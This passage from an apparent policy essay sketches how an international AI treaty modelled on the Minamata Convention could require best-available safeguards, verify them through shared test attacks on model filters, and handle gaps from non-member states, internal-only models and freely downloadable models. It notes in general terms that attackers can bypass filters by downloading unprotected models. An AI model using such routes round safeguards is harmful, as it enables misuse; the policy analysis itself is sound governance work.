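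### What an AI treaty would need

The drafters of an AI treaty could borrow the basic structure, with an annex listing the kinds of model it covers, a duty to require BAT for new ones, and guidance that member states can update without renegotiating the text. They would have to shorten the deadlines. If a treaty took effect in January 2028 with a four-year phase-in, governments would not have to act until 2032, and developers would have replaced their models many times by then. Because developers replace models so quickly, a rule for new ones would soon cover most of those that companies offer as a service, whereas a rule for new power plants can take decades to affect most of the industry.

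Copying the Minamata allowance for national circumstances into an AI treaty would be dangerous. Much of the benefit of a better mercury filter is local, so a poor country that delays installing one bears much of the harm. But if one country accepts a weaker filter against biological weapons because its developers can't afford a better one, attackers anywhere can use those developers' models. It would be safer to keep a single standard and help poorer countries meet it, for example by paying for a shared testing service. Few of them have a frontier developer, so this might cost much less than replacing old smelters.

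National reports would not be enough to check compliance, because a government that hopes its companies will win the AI race has a motive to overstate their safeguards. Member states could let a joint technical body run the same test attacks on every covered model. Governments would worry about exposing commercial or military secrets, but testers can attack a filter with the same access as an ordinary user, without a copy of the model. Testing whether the model has a hidden dangerous ability requires much deeper access.

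### Whom such a treaty would miss

The Minamata Convention's duty to use best available techniques (BAT) doesn't apply to small-scale gold mining, the largest source of mercury in the air, because a government can't easily make millions of informal miners use modern equipment. The drafters covered this kind of mining in a separate article that relies on national plans. An AI treaty would have similar gaps.

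The most obvious problem with a treaty is that some states may not join. A treaty without the United States or China would leave many of the leading developers under no duty from their own government. Members could still refuse to let outside companies sell models that fell short of the standard, much as the EU already applies its AI Act to American companies that want European customers. This would work on companies that need access to members' markets, but it would not stop a developer that gives its model away or sells nothing to members.

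A rule that depends on sale or release would not cover models that a company uses only internally. These models may be more capable than anything on the market, and ARI reports evidence that they can reach dangerous capability thresholds before the public has access to them. The American state laws address internal use more clearly than the AI Act, whose application to work inside a laboratory is disputed. Under the state laws, developers must explain in their frameworks how they manage the risks of internal use, and must send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months, but the laws don't require good safeguards. A treaty could cover internal models by applying from the start of training, but members would first have to find out that a model existed.

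Freely downloadable models are the hardest case, since no later rule can add a filter to copies that people already have. Releasing one can also reduce other developers' duties, because the Code of Practice exempts a model from its security requirements if a more capable model is already public. Suppose a developer outside the treaty releases a model that scores 80 on some capability scale. The Code would then no longer require a provider in Paris to protect its private model, which scores 75, from theft, even though neither the provider nor its government had any say in the release.

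That may be acceptable for theft, but extending the exemption to filters would let the least careful developer in the world set the standard for the rest. California's law is a better precedent. It excludes the risk from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere, but only if the other source is not a foundation model, the law's term for a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore can't excuse its model's answers by pointing to a competitor's. An AI treaty with similar wording would keep its members' filters in place even after a developer outside the treaty released an unprotected model. The filters would still stop people who lack the skill or hardware to run a large model themselves, but not a capable attacker, who would download the unprotected one.
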